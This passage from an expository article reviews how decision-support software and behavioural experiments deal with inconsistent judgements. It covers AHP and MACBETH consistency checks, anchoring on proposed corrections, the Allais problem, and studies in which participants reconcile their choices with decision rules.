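Waldemar Koczkodaj's index scores every set of three options separately and takes the worst score. For each set it computes q and then 1 − q or 1 − 1/q, whichever is between 0 and 1. In the five-option example the worst set is a, b and e, with 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The person then sees three judgements that form a minimal conflict. This index has no validated threshold, as Bozóki and colleagues note, so a program using it would have to make up its own rule for when to interrupt.

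Other programs flag individual judgements. They divide each stated ratio by the ratio of the fitted weights and look for the results furthest from 1. BPMSG's program flags the top three. In the five-option example these are b over a, which is off by a factor of 2.2, the tie between b and e (2.1), and a over e (1.8), the same three that Koczkodaj's index finds. With only three options, the method can't single out a judgement, because conflicting ratios are all off by the same factor. For the woman's judgements about the flats, that factor is 1.44.

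A program can also propose a replacement answer, such as the ratio of the fitted weights. For a and b that ratio is 1.09, so on a whole-number scale the program would propose calling them equally good. If the person agrees, the CR falls from 0.07 to about 0.03. But now a ties with b, b ties with e, and a is still 4 times as good as e, so the answers still violate transitivity.

The three approaches leave her with different amounts of work:

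| What the person sees | In the five-option example | What she has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A score | 0.07, acceptable | Whether to look for a problem at all |
| The worst triple | The judgements about a, b and e | Which one to change, and to what |
| A judgement with a proposed value | "b is twice as good as a"; proposed: equally good | Whether to accept |

Ishizaka and Siraj criticise programs that single out the worst judgement. These programs don't explain their choice, and people may change a judgement "under the pressure of the software" and end up with a ranking they don't want. With the triple, the reason is visible, because anyone can multiply two of the ratios and see that the result doesn't equal the third.

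Programs can also check for inconsistency while the person is still answering. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) computes separate random indices for matrices with missing judgements. In its example, a person compares six summer houses in fifteen judgements. With the usual random index for a complete matrix, the score stays below 0.10 even after the last judgement, so no warning appears. With the corrected index, the score jumps at the seventh judgement, and the person can reconsider it while she still remembers why she gave it.

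Ishizaka and Siraj's own method intervenes earlier still. To link n options, a person needs n − 1 judgements that don't imply one another, and the program accepts those freely. Every later judgement must agree with what the earlier ones imply, within a tolerance, or the program suggests a correction. Because the method does not allow strong local conflicts, it protects people from slips but also prevents someone who firmly holds conflicting judgements from recording them.

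### Categories and suggestions in MACBETH

In MACBETH, a person says which of two options is more attractive and then chooses a category for the difference: very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. If she is unsure, she can choose a range, such as "weak or moderate". Her answers are consistent if the options can be given numbers such that a difference in a higher category is always larger than a difference in a lower one. The categories have no fixed widths.

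This makes the standard looser than AHP's, so MACBETH would accept some judgements that AHP flags. The woman's ratios roughly correspond to calling all three differences between A, B and C moderate. The difference between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, but all three can be moderate if the category is wide enough. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 fit if "moderate" covers differences from 1.5 to 4.5.

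Suppose instead that she calls the difference between A and B moderate, and the differences between B and C and between A and C weak. The difference between A and C has to be larger than the one between A and B, because it also includes the difference between B and C. But a weak difference must be smaller than a moderate one, so no numbers fit her answers.

The software runs this test, using linear programming, each time she enters a judgement. When a judgement causes a conflict, the software looks for ways to restore consistency with as few category changes as possible. Here, she can resolve the conflict in one step by either raising A–C to moderate or lowering A–B to weak. Moving B–C to any other category doesn't help. The suggestions resemble other multicriteria tools' lists of smallest repairs, except that they move judgements up or down instead of deleting them.

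Any MACBETH suggestion she accepts removes the whole conflict, whereas an AHP program may only require a lower inconsistency score. But MACBETH cannot calculate a scale while a conflict remains, so she has to change or withdraw an answer even if she regards the conflict as trivial.

MACBETH's use of words rather than numbers may also affect how coherent people's answers are. In *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues had 120 students compare universities, each using one of four formats. Those who stated differences as numbers were the least coherent. MACBETH also asks about differences, but in words, so the finding may not apply to it.

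### Anchoring on the proposed value

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. If a program proposes that A is 4 times as good as C, the woman may settle on or near 4, whether or not 4 describes her preferences better than 3 did.

This matters more because there is no single correct proposal. For A over C, the ratio of the fitted weights is 4.3, but the fit includes the disputed judgement. The other two judgements alone imply 9. The proposal also depends on the order of the questions. If she compares A with B and A with C before she compares B with C, then B over C becomes the judgement under test, and the implied value is 1. So with the same three judgements, she may read that A is much better than C or that B and C are equally good, depending on the program and the order.

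Several experiments suggest that people move towards the output of a decision tool. Cavallo and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Ralph Keeney and co-authors, in which people ranked some options, worked through a formal scoring method and ranked the options again. Of these people, 80% changed their ranking, mostly towards the method's result. In 2011, Ishizaka and co-authors reported a similar effect among people who saw the ranking that AHP had computed from their judgements. The effect also appeared in a later experiment with AHP, MACBETH and a simpler scoring method.

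It is hard to say how much of this is anchoring. Participants may have learnt something from the exercise, and the output came from their own judgements, so moving towards it may have been sensible. In a 1997 experiment by Eelko Huizingh and Hans Vrolijk, participants choosing a room to rent were more satisfied with AHP's result than with a random selection, so people don't like every result equally. None of these experiments isolated anchoring, which would require giving people with the same conflict different proposed values and seeing whether their revisions differ.

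Showing a person more than one proposal should reduce the influence of any single number. *Preference elicitation from inconsistent judgments using multi‐objective optimization* (2012) describes a program that searches for weights that are close to both her direct judgments (A is 3 times C) and her indirect ones (A is 9 times C, by way of B), while contradicting as few of her stated preferences as possible. These aims conflict, so the program offers a range of solutions and she chooses one. A program can also show her the conflict without proposing any value.

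### Do people prefer the adjusted results?

All these methods rest on the assumption that less conflict means a better picture of what the person wants. Linares Llamas (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested this with 18 graduate students, who compared five compact cars overall and for their looks. An algorithm then removed the intransitivities and produced a new ranking. In a questionnaire, most of the students said that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. Linares Llamas concludes that removing intransitivities may not be worth the effort.

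Later papers sometimes put this more strongly. Ishizaka and Siraj cite the experiment as showing that people prefer the original results, but "not better" could also mean no different, and a majority of 18 can be as few as ten people. *A note on consistency improvements of AHP paired comparison data* (Gaul and Gastes, 2012) similarly concludes that adjusting judgements for consistency does not necessarily lead to acceptable weights.

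The students in Linares Llamas's experiment had no say in the changes, and he suggested repeating it with people revising their own judgements. Ishizaka and Antoniades did so with 62 participants. Each compared five ways of getting from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport (train, coach, taxi, car sharing and their own car) and also judged how close five cities were to Portsmouth. If the CR was 0.10 or more, the software pointed out the most inconsistent judgement and invited the participant to revise it. Participants could decline and move to the next, and this continued until the CR fell below 0.10 or they had considered every judgement.

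At the end, participants saw three rankings, based on their original judgements, their revised judgements and an automatic correction, without knowing which was which. For travel, 12 participants chose the original ranking as best matching their preferences, 13 the revised and 14 the automatic one, which is about what random choice would give. For the cities, 12 chose the original, 18 the revised and only 4 the automatic one. The difference between 12 and 18 is not statistically significant.

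The cities' true distances are known, so the results can be checked against them. The original judgements came closest for 18 people, the automatic correction for 7 and the revised judgements for 6. However, the average errors, added up over the five cities, were 0.233 for the original weights, 0.226 for the revised ones and 0.352 for the automatic ones. On average, the automatic correction made the weights much less accurate, while people's own revisions hardly changed their accuracy. Ishizaka and Antoniades call the effort of interactive revision "questionable". That seems fair for these two tasks, though if the original and revised rankings were nearly the same, asking people to choose between them could not reveal much.

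They also report that consistency improved in every case, 39 for travel and 34 for the cities. *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction* (Antoniades and Ishizaka, 2014), an earlier account of the first 31 participants, leaves out everyone whose CR did not change, either because it was below 0.10 from the start or because they declined every revision. If the later counts follow the same rule, a success rate of 100% is nearly guaranteed. Antoniades and Ishizaka treat declining every revision as a preference for the original ranking, but they leave out the people who did so when counting which ranking participants preferred.

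## Arguing for a rule, or showing people their own two answers

Participants in the AHP experiments could revise their own ratios, but they had no way to question the rule that ratios must multiply. In the study of choice under risk, people have argued about the rules themselves since May 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais gave the American statistician Leonard Savage two imaginary choices between gambles at a symposium in Paris. Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. He decided he had made a mistake, but Allais thought the rule was wrong.

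### The Allais problem

The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain (1A) and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing (1B). The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million (2A) and a 10% chance of 500 million (2B), with nothing otherwise. Many people choose 1A and 2B. In the first choice, a certain fortune seems too good to risk. In the second, 10% and 11% seem about the same, so they choose the bigger prize.

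Savage pictured the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In millions of francs, the prizes are:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 2A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The standard here is *independence*, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two a person prefers. (Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, requires the same thing in this case.) The two lotteries here are the payoffs on tickets 1–11. X pays 100 million for certain, and Y pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Option 1A is an 11% chance of X and an 89% chance of 100 million, and 1B is the same with Y in place of X. Option 2A is an 11% chance of X and an 89% chance of nothing, and 2B is the same with Y in place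 of X. Under independence, anyone who prefers 1A to 1B must prefer X to Y, and anyone who prefers 2B to 2A must prefer Y to X.

The contradiction also shows up in *expected utility theory*, which includes independence. The theory assumes that each prize has a utility, u, for a person, who picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability:

```
1A over 1B:   u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)
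so:           0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

2B over 2A:   0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)
so:           0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)
```

No utilities satisfy both results, so the two judgements form a minimal conflict.

Savage had chosen 1A and 2B. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he explains why he changed his mind. If one of tickets 12–100 comes up, both options in a pair give the same result, so only tickets 1–11 matter. On those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between X and Y. He preferred X, so he kept 1A, switched from 2B to 2A and concluded that he had corrected an error. He admitted that his original answers still attracted him. He compared himself to a man who orders a radio with his new car because the extra cost seems trifling next to the car's price, then realises that he would never pay so much for a radio if he already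 owned the car.

Switching from 1A to 1B would have satisfied independence just as well, and someone who looks at tickets 1–11 and prefers Y should do that instead.

According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), Allais meant his problem as an argument about "the rational man", not as a report on how real people behave. One defence of choosing 1A and 2B is that the zeros in the table are not all the same outcome. Someone who draws ticket 1 has thrown away a certain fortune if they hold 1B, but has only missed a prize they never expected to win if they hold 2B. If the first loss is worse, the two choices don't conflict. But if outcomes count as different whenever people feel differently about them, no choices could violate independence.

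### Experiments with written arguments

One way to test Savage's view is to give people his reasoning and see whether they change their answers as he did. Kenneth MacCrimmon tried this with business executives in 1968. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes how the executives made some choices, read arguments for and against five rules of decision theory, and discussed the rules with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. He then let them revise their choices. Most choices fitted the rules either from the start or after the discussion, but this result doesn't separate executives who changed their choices to fit the rules from those whose choices already did. Later researchers also worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the discussion.

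Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used only written arguments in their 1974 experiment. Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices in a version of the Allais problem. Those who had violated independence then read Savage's argument against their choices, and those who had respected it read Allais's. When they chose again, violations were still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, participants read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing, yet most of them then respected independence in the Allais problem.

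Similar experiments also gave mixed results. In 1974, Herbert Moskowitz had people read one argument for independence and one against, and their choices moved slightly towards independence. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson had people rate 20 rules and found that their choices often contradicted their ratings. In 2017, Vincent Eli taught participants independence, a rule based on Allais's reasoning, and a third rule that conflicts with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would.

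In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück. This time the choices were real, because the computer picked one of each person's 32 choices at random and paid out the result. Everyone again read only the argument against their own first answers. The results were:

| First answers | Argument they read | People | Respected independence afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards |
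|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected independence | Allais's | 87 | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated independence | Savage's | 60 | 32 | 19 | 9 |

The Allais pattern is choosing 1A and 2B, and the reverse pattern is choosing 1B and 2A. Sixty-five people switched between respecting independence and violating it, but the number of violations only rose from 60 to 61. The two patterns were about equally common at first, but after the arguments 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 the reverse. Humphrey and Kruse presented no argument for the reverse pattern and know of none, which may explain why people abandoned it.

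Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people moved from respecting independence to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way. But many more people read Allais's argument, and Savage's did at least as well by the share of readers who switched. The 31 were 36% of those who read Allais's argument. At most 42 people started with the Allais pattern, so the 16 who switched to respecting independence were at least 38% of them.

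The experiment had no group that chose again without reading an argument, so some of the switching may be ordinary wavering, like the 12–14% that Boerstler and colleagues found for controversial pairs of patients. But wavering doesn't explain why 31 of the 33 people who stopped respecting independence ended up with the pattern that the argument favoured.

People who switched after reading an argument may have been persuaded or merely compliant. Humphrey and Kruse point out that people who only wanted to go along with the experimenter would have followed both arguments equally often, but 53% followed Savage's and 36% followed Allais's. This shows that the content of the arguments mattered, but some people may still have complied with each. Better evidence comes from Kruse's doctoral thesis (2022), in which people who read both arguments switched as often as people who read only the opposing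 one.

Humphrey and Kruse were also planning a follow-up on Allais's other well-known problem. In one version, people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These preferences also violate independence, because the second choice is the first with all chances divided by four. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both the 2024 paper and its 2025 successor, people often kept the choices that violated the rule.

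The results of all these experiments depend on how well the arguments were written. If the argument for Allais's side is better written, more people will choose as he did, whatever the merits of the independence axiom.

### One investment decision in seven framings

Benjamin and colleagues showed people two of their own answers to what expected utility theory treats as the same question and asked, without arguing for a rule, whether the answers should match. The participants, 596 Cornell students with an average age of about 21, made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Of these, 237 returned two to four weeks later for a second session, and most of the published figures are for this group.

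The choices came from a single decision tree, with payoffs in dollars to spend each year from age 65. In one version, the investor chooses at age 35 between a safe plan, A, which pays $100,000, and a risky plan, B. Under B, the investment has an even chance of doing well or badly by age 50, when the investor makes another choice:

| Situation at 50 | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Investment did well | E: $150,000 | F: even chance of $225,000 or $108,000 |
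| Investment did badly | C: $72,000 | D: even chance of $108,000 or $52,000 |

A complete plan consists of a first choice, A or B, and then one choice for each situation. For example, BDE means choosing B, then D if things go badly and E if they go well.

The software presented the decisions in seven framings. According to expected utility theory, people should make the same choice in each framing as in the next, which gives six rules:

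| Rule | One framing | The next framing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One choice at 50, shown alone | The same choice, with the rest of the tree in grey |
| 2 | One choice at 50, with the rest in grey | Both choices at 50, made before knowing which will arise |
| 3 | Both choices at 50, made in advance | A whole plan, starting with A or B |
| 4 | A whole plan, chosen step by step | Two whole plans side by side on the tree |
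| 5 | Two whole plans on the tree | The same plans as two-stage gambles |
| 6 | Two-stage gambles | One-stage gambles with the same overall chances |

Rule 6 is the easiest to check by hand. As a two-stage gamble, BDE gives an even chance of $150,000 or a second gamble, with an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. As a one-stage gamble, it gives a 50% chance of $150,000 and a 25% chance of each of the other amounts. When participants compared BDE with BDF, 25% picked one particular plan in the two-stage framing and 43% picked it in the one-stage framing.

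Benjamin and colleagues prove that these six rules, transitivity and two technical assumptions are together equivalent to expected utility theory for decisions spread over time. They split independence into small steps because people who haven't studied economics find the full rule hard to understand. If participants can see what each step requires, they don't need an explanation that might push them towards accepting it.

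### What participants could answer

After making 37 choices, participants reviewed pairs of them. If two answers conflicted, the screen showed both, with a note that the participant had chosen one option in one question "but in another question" had chosen the other. Participants were then asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices.

A participant who answered that different choices made sense kept both and gave a reason. One who answered that the choices should be the same had four options:

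- choose the first option in both questions
- choose the second option in both questions
- decide that different choices make sense after all, and keep both answers
- decide that different choices make sense after all, and reverse both answers

Participants who changed at least one answer then saw a preview of their new choices, confirmed them and gave a reason. They could not withdraw an answer or record a tie, although "equally good" was one of the reasons they could give. They could reject a rule for one pair at a time but could not drop it altogether, whereas participants in an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck could.

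When a participant's choices formed a cycle, the software reported that it could not work out how to rank the three, four or five plans involved, and invited the participant to rank them. Participants could not give ties, but they could tick a box to decline. No ranking contains a cycle, so everyone who gave one became transitive, including people who had no real preference among the plans.

Each session went through the conflicts between framings, then the cycles, and then both again. The second round was useful because changing an answer can move a conflict instead of removing it. Suppose someone choosing between C and D picks D, D, C and C in the first four framings. Only the second and third answers conflict. Changing the third answer to D resolves that conflict but creates a new one between the third and fourth.

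### How far the answers moved

Participants resolved 46.0% of the conflicts between framings when the software showed them. The software also showed pairs that already matched, about half of the total, to check whether people change their answers simply because someone asks. Participants changed those answers only 1.9% of the time. They also ranked the plans in 72.9% of the 591 cycles they saw.

Participants started with 22.4% of all possible conflicts between framings and had 8.4% by the end of the second session. The typical participant went from six conflicts to two in the first session. Some conflicts came back between sessions, but by the end of the second, the typical participant had one and a third of participants had none. Under rule 6, the rate fell from 26.1% to 8.9%.

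Cycles fell even further, from 38.1% to 5.3% of those possible. Yet before making any choices, participants had read about a man who prefers a first prize to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. 54% said they could imagine feeling that way, so many participants could imagine having a cycle but still gave a ranking when the software asked for one. Similarly, students in Tversky's 1969 study who had made intransitive choices endorsed transitivity once he pointed out the conflict.

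When people revised their answers, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake, and in 38.4% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. When they kept conflicting answers, they said in 56.8% of cases that the situations were different enough, and in 24.9% that some of the options were equally good.

Rule 3 was the one exception to the trend, with a conflict rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Under this rule, someone choosing between C and D should choose the same way whether or not they first turned down A. Breaking the rule is consistent with the defence of the usual answers to the Allais problem, that turning down a guaranteed sum can affect how people feel about what comes next.

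Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that people who have turned down option A judge later payoffs partly against the certain sum they gave up. Their model predicts that these people will take more risks, but roughly equal numbers became more cautious and less cautious. The conflict rate for rule 3 may have stayed up because conflicts moved from one pair of framings to the next, since changing an answer to satisfy rule 2 or rule 4 can break rule 3. But conflicts could also move into the pairs for rules 2, 4 and 5, and the rates for those pairs fell.

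In their experiment, Benjamin and colleagues looked for a framing in which people's first answers were close to their final answers, which would make reconsideration unnecessary, but they found none. People also did not generally move towards the answers they had given in the simpler framings.

### Did people become less cautious?

People chose the riskier options slightly more often as they reconsidered their choices, but their average risk aversion, estimated with a statistical model, did not change systematically. The model measures risk aversion on a scale where 0 means caring only about the average payoff and higher numbers mean more caution. The typical estimate at the start was about 0.67. For the payoffs in the example, only people above about 1.58 should choose the safe options, and the threshold was the same or higher in the other versions that the returning participants saw.

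At a risk aversion of 0.67, F is worth about as much as a guaranteed $159,000, so someone with that level of caution should prefer it to the $150,000 from E. Most students should therefore have chosen the risky option almost every time, and their mistakes would have been cautious choices. With fewer mistakes, people would take more risks without becoming less risk-averse. According to the model, the variance of the errors fell by about 70%.

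Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the finding about risk aversion depends on the model being right. The model also counts every departure from expected utility theory as an error. Errors would also have fallen if participants had worked out which answers the researchers wanted and given those answers.

### Are the reconsidered answers better?

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered answers are closer to what a person would want after thinking the matter through without mistakes. They acknowledge they haven't validated this assumption, and suggest checking whether people later make real investments that match their reconsidered answers.

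Their best evidence comes from comparing the two sessions. Agreement between the sessions rose from 68.1% for first answers to 72.2% for final answers, and from 72.5% to 77.7% among people who saw the same payoffs both times. If people had removed conflicts arbitrarily, their final answers would have agreed no better across sessions than their first answers did.

This is some evidence that people were settling on stable preferences, but agreement would also rise if more people chose the same popular option. Suppose 70% of people choose the risky option in each session, independently of what they chose before. A person's answers in the two sessions will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the share rises to 75%, agreement rises to 62.5%, although nobody has learned anything about their own preferences. A stricter test would check whether people's final answers in the second session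 match their own final answers from the first better than they match other people's.

The reasons people gave for revising also only partly fit the assumption. Benjamin and colleagues count "made me change what I want" as support for the rules, on the grounds that thinking helped participants understand their preferences. But participants who gave this reason didn't say their first answers had been wrong. The questions may have created new preferences instead of revealing existing ones.

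Demand effects are harder to rule out. People rarely changed matching answers, which shows that they don't change an answer just because someone asks about it. But someone who had guessed that the researchers wanted consistency would also leave matching answers alone and change only the conflicting ones. Participants said they chose what they thought the researchers wanted in only 1% of their revisions and 3% of their refusals to revise, but Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on these figures.

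They also found hints in their own screens. The word "but" suggested that the participant had made a mistake, so they recommend "and" instead. Options they regarded as the same also had the same letter across framings, so participants could make their answers match without thinking about the payoffs. As further checks, they propose giving the same letter to options that differ, and asking people whether they want to change a revised answer back.

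Fatigue could have affected the results in either direction. The survey took the returning participants over an hour on average in the first session and almost as long in the second. Participants who said that different choices made sense got one more question, while changing an answer took at least three more steps, so tired participants had a reason to leave conflicts alone. But unresolved conflicts came up again in the second round, whereas the software repeated only a quarter of the matching pairs. Anyone who noticed this could avoid questions by making their answers match. Benjamin and colleagues mention that people may have revised their answers because they disliked being asked about conflicts.

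The results also depend on which framings the researchers treat as equivalent. Rule 5 requires, among other things, that people not care when they learn how their investment has done. But someone who learns at 50 rather than 65 that it went badly has 15 more years to plan for a smaller retirement income. Benjamin and colleagues didn't test this requirement separately because the only difference on the screen would have been an age label, which they expected participants to overlook. If participants did overlook it, their matching answers don't show that they didn't care when they found out.

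## An experiment that lets people change the choice, the rule or neither

Participants in the retirement experiment could reject a rule for one pair of answers, but nobody had asked them beforehand whether they accepted the rule. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, pick rules that they wanted their choices to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and at the end they saw every case in which their choices broke a rule they had picked.

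This makes the rule one of the person's own judgements, so they can resolve a conflict by dropping it. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding both the rule and their choices. Like Benjamin and colleagues, they assume that revised answers are closer to what people want. Their reason is that people who see the rule and their choices together have more information.

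### Picking the rules

The experiment covered six rules, each paired with a *control rule*, a deliberately unappealing opposite. In the table, a mixture of A and C is a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise.

| Rule | What it requires | Its control |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whoever chooses A from A, B and C also chooses A from A and B | Chooses B from A and B |
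| Dominance | If A gives a better chance than B of winning more than any given amount, choose A | Choose B |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | Prefers C to A |
| Independence | Whoever prefers A to B prefers A mixed with C to B mixed with C | Prefers B mixed with C |
| Branch independence | Whoever prefers A mixed with C to B mixed with C also prefers A mixed with D to B mixed with D | Prefers B mixed with D |
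| Consistency | Whoever prefers A to B does so again when the same question comes back | Prefers B the next time |

The usual answers to the Allais problem break branch independence directly, because the two pairs of gambles differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay.

Participants saw each rule as rows of coloured circles with a short written description. Each circle stood for a lottery with prizes between $0 and $30, but participants did not know which lottery. Six of the 18 rules were meaningless ones about unrelated lotteries, which made it harder to notice that the others came in opposite pairs. Participants had to look at each rule for at least 30 seconds before deciding.

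Picking a rule could affect participants' pay, because dice selected one decision at the end of the session to determine what each person earned on top of a $7 fee. If the dice selected independence of irrelevant alternatives, for example, the participant chose one lottery from a set of three. If she had picked the rule, the software then chose that lottery for her over one of the other two. If she had not, she made the second choice herself. Picking a rule therefore saved her a decision but left the result to the software, which was worthwhile only if she expected to agree with that result nearly every time. Someone who wanted to follow a rule only in some cases could leave both the rule and its control unpicked.

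At this stage, the software did not show participants which rule it was applying. Otherwise, a participant who had picked the control for consistency could have named the lottery she liked less and received the one she liked more.

About 85% of participants picked each rule, from 82% for branch independence to 90% for dominance. About 10% picked each control rule, from 5% for the consistency control to 15% for the branch independence control. 60% of participants picked all six rules, and 65% picked no control rule. Participants were clearly not agreeing to whatever appeared on the screen, or picking rules just to avoid making decisions.

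The control rules can't eliminate every demand effect. A participant who guesses that researchers approve of sensible rules will pick transitivity and refuse its opposite, just as someone who cares about transitivity would. Herweg and colleagues also report a criticism that the nonsensical control rules may have made the ordinary rules look more attractive by contrast.

### Choosing lotteries

Participants next made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck modelled the questions on earlier experiments in which many people broke the rules, so the number of violations is weak evidence of how often people break them in ordinary life.

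One set of questions used a decoy. Participants chose between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10. In a separate question, they chose among those two lotteries and a 20% chance of $7. Nobody has a reason to take the $7 lottery, since the $10 lottery has the same odds and a larger prize. But including it can make the $10 lottery look better, and some people chose the $6 lottery when they had two options but the $10 lottery when they had three.

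The dominance questions were harder. One of them, which Nielsen and Rehbeck list in their appendix, offers these two lotteries:

```
A:   10% chance of $1.25    5% chance of $9       85% chance of $9.75
B:    5% chance of $1.25    5% chance of $1.50    90% chance of $9.75
```

A may look better because two of its three prizes are large. Numbering 100 tickets, as Savage did, shows why it is worse:

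| Lottery | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–10 | Tickets 11–15 | Tickets 16–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.25 | $1.25 | $9 | $9.75 |
| B | $1.25 | $1.50 | $9.75 | $9.75 |

B pays at least as much as A on every ticket and more on ten of them. Participants did not see this table. Of the roughly 99 people who had picked the dominance rule, 59 chose A.

Picking a rule did not help people follow it. People who had picked a rule broke it in 30% of the questions that tested it, compared with 24% for people who had not picked it. The difference is not statistically significant.

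### The reconciliation screen

For each conflict, participants saw the rule and the relevant choices together. The colours of the circles matched the actual lotteries, so that people could see how the rule applied. For the decoy question, the screen contained roughly this information:

```
Rule you picked:   black from black, grey and white   →   black from black and grey
Your choices:      black from black, grey and white       grey from black and grey

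black = 20% chance of $10     grey = 40% chance of $6     white = 20% chance of $7
```

Text below this explained why the rule would have led to a different choice from the participant's own. It did not describe either the choice or the rule as wrong, and the wording was the same for the control rules. Participants had also read that there were no right or wrong answers and that they were "under no obligation" to make their choices and rules agree.

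Participants could change one or more lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. In the example, choosing black both times or grey both times would satisfy the rule. Clicking on a lottery or the rule changed its status, and participants could switch back and forth as often as they liked.

Nielsen and Rehbeck stress that the screen favoured neither changing the choices nor dropping the rule. But every answer started as the participant had left it, so participants could keep a conflict by doing nothing and had to click at least once to resolve it.

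Participants could not withdraw a lottery choice without making the opposite one, call two lotteries equally good, or limit the rule to certain cases. These limits matter most for the consistency rule, which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested with pairs of lotteries that people in an earlier experiment had found nearly equally good. Someone who gave different answers to the same question may not have minded which lottery she got, but she had no way to report that.

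Each conflict appeared on its own screen. A person who broke the dominance rule in four questions saw four screens and could make an exception in one of them. Participants saw six conflicts on average, and the number ranged from 0 to 22.

The dice could select either an original or a revised choice for payment, so people had a reason to answer carefully both times. Before the revisions, participants ranked the rules they had picked against a $1 bonus. Of all participants, 46% were willing to give up the dollar to have their revised choices count for at least one rule. Many of the others may have seen little to gain, since the expected values of the lotteries in a question differed by less than $1.75 on average.

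### What people changed

The 468 conflicts with the ordinary rules and the 124 conflicts with the control rules ended as follows:

| Outcome | Ordinary rules | Control rules |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Changed choices without fitting the rule, or changed both | 3% | 11% |

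When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an ordinary rule by changing one or the other, they changed the choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people usually regarded their lottery choices as the mistake.

People who pick control rules may be unusual, perhaps more confused or more obedient. To allow for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck looked separately at people who had picked both an ordinary rule and its opposite, the control. They changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the ordinary rule and 19% of conflicts with the control, so the gap doesn't depend on comparing two different groups.

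The 20% for the control rules is still a reason not to treat every changed choice as a corrected mistake. In those cases, people gave up a lottery they had chosen to satisfy a rule they had no good reason to follow. Some of the 47% presumably also changed their choice just to satisfy a rule, though it was a better one.

A similar experiment on choices with unknown probabilities, *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), also found people who regarded some of their own choices as mistakes after further thought. But the results of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment differ a great deal from rule to rule:

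| Rule | Conflicts | Choices changed | Rule dropped | Conflict left | Other | Choices changed to fit the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% | 14% of 42 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% | 44% of 16 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% | 0% of 22 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% | 24% of 29 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% | 25% of 8 |
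| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% | 43% of 7 |

The overall figure of 47% therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Dominance accounts for 41% of the conflicts because four questions tested it and people often got them wrong. In the other conflicts, people changed their choices 59% of the time.

Dominance also accounts for 41 of the 59 times that someone dropped an ordinary rule, although more people had picked it than any other rule. These participants probably saw that the rule conflicted with a choice they liked and did not see why, since it is hard to believe they decided they preferred worse chances of winning money.

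### Why people left conflicts alone

People left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved after seeing them. Nielsen and Rehbeck consider effort the most obvious explanation. Participants had already thought about their choices once, and may not have felt it was worth reconsidering them to slightly improve a lottery that the dice would probably not select.

If effort matters, people should leave more conflicts unchanged as they get tired. In the main experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unchanged the first time they had the chance to revise choices under a given rule, and 40% the last time. This difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger in a second treatment, in which participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of letting the software apply the rule. In that treatment, the share of conflicts left unchanged rose from 33% to 65%.

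People in the $1 treatment picked more rules, including more control rules, and so had more conflicts. Overall they revised 51% of their conflicts with the ordinary rules, compared with 63% in the main treatment. Fatigue probably didn't cause all of that difference. A person who picks a rule to save a dollar may think it is right most of the time, and would then have no reason to resolve an occasional conflict. But this doesn't explain why people revised less at the end than at the beginning.

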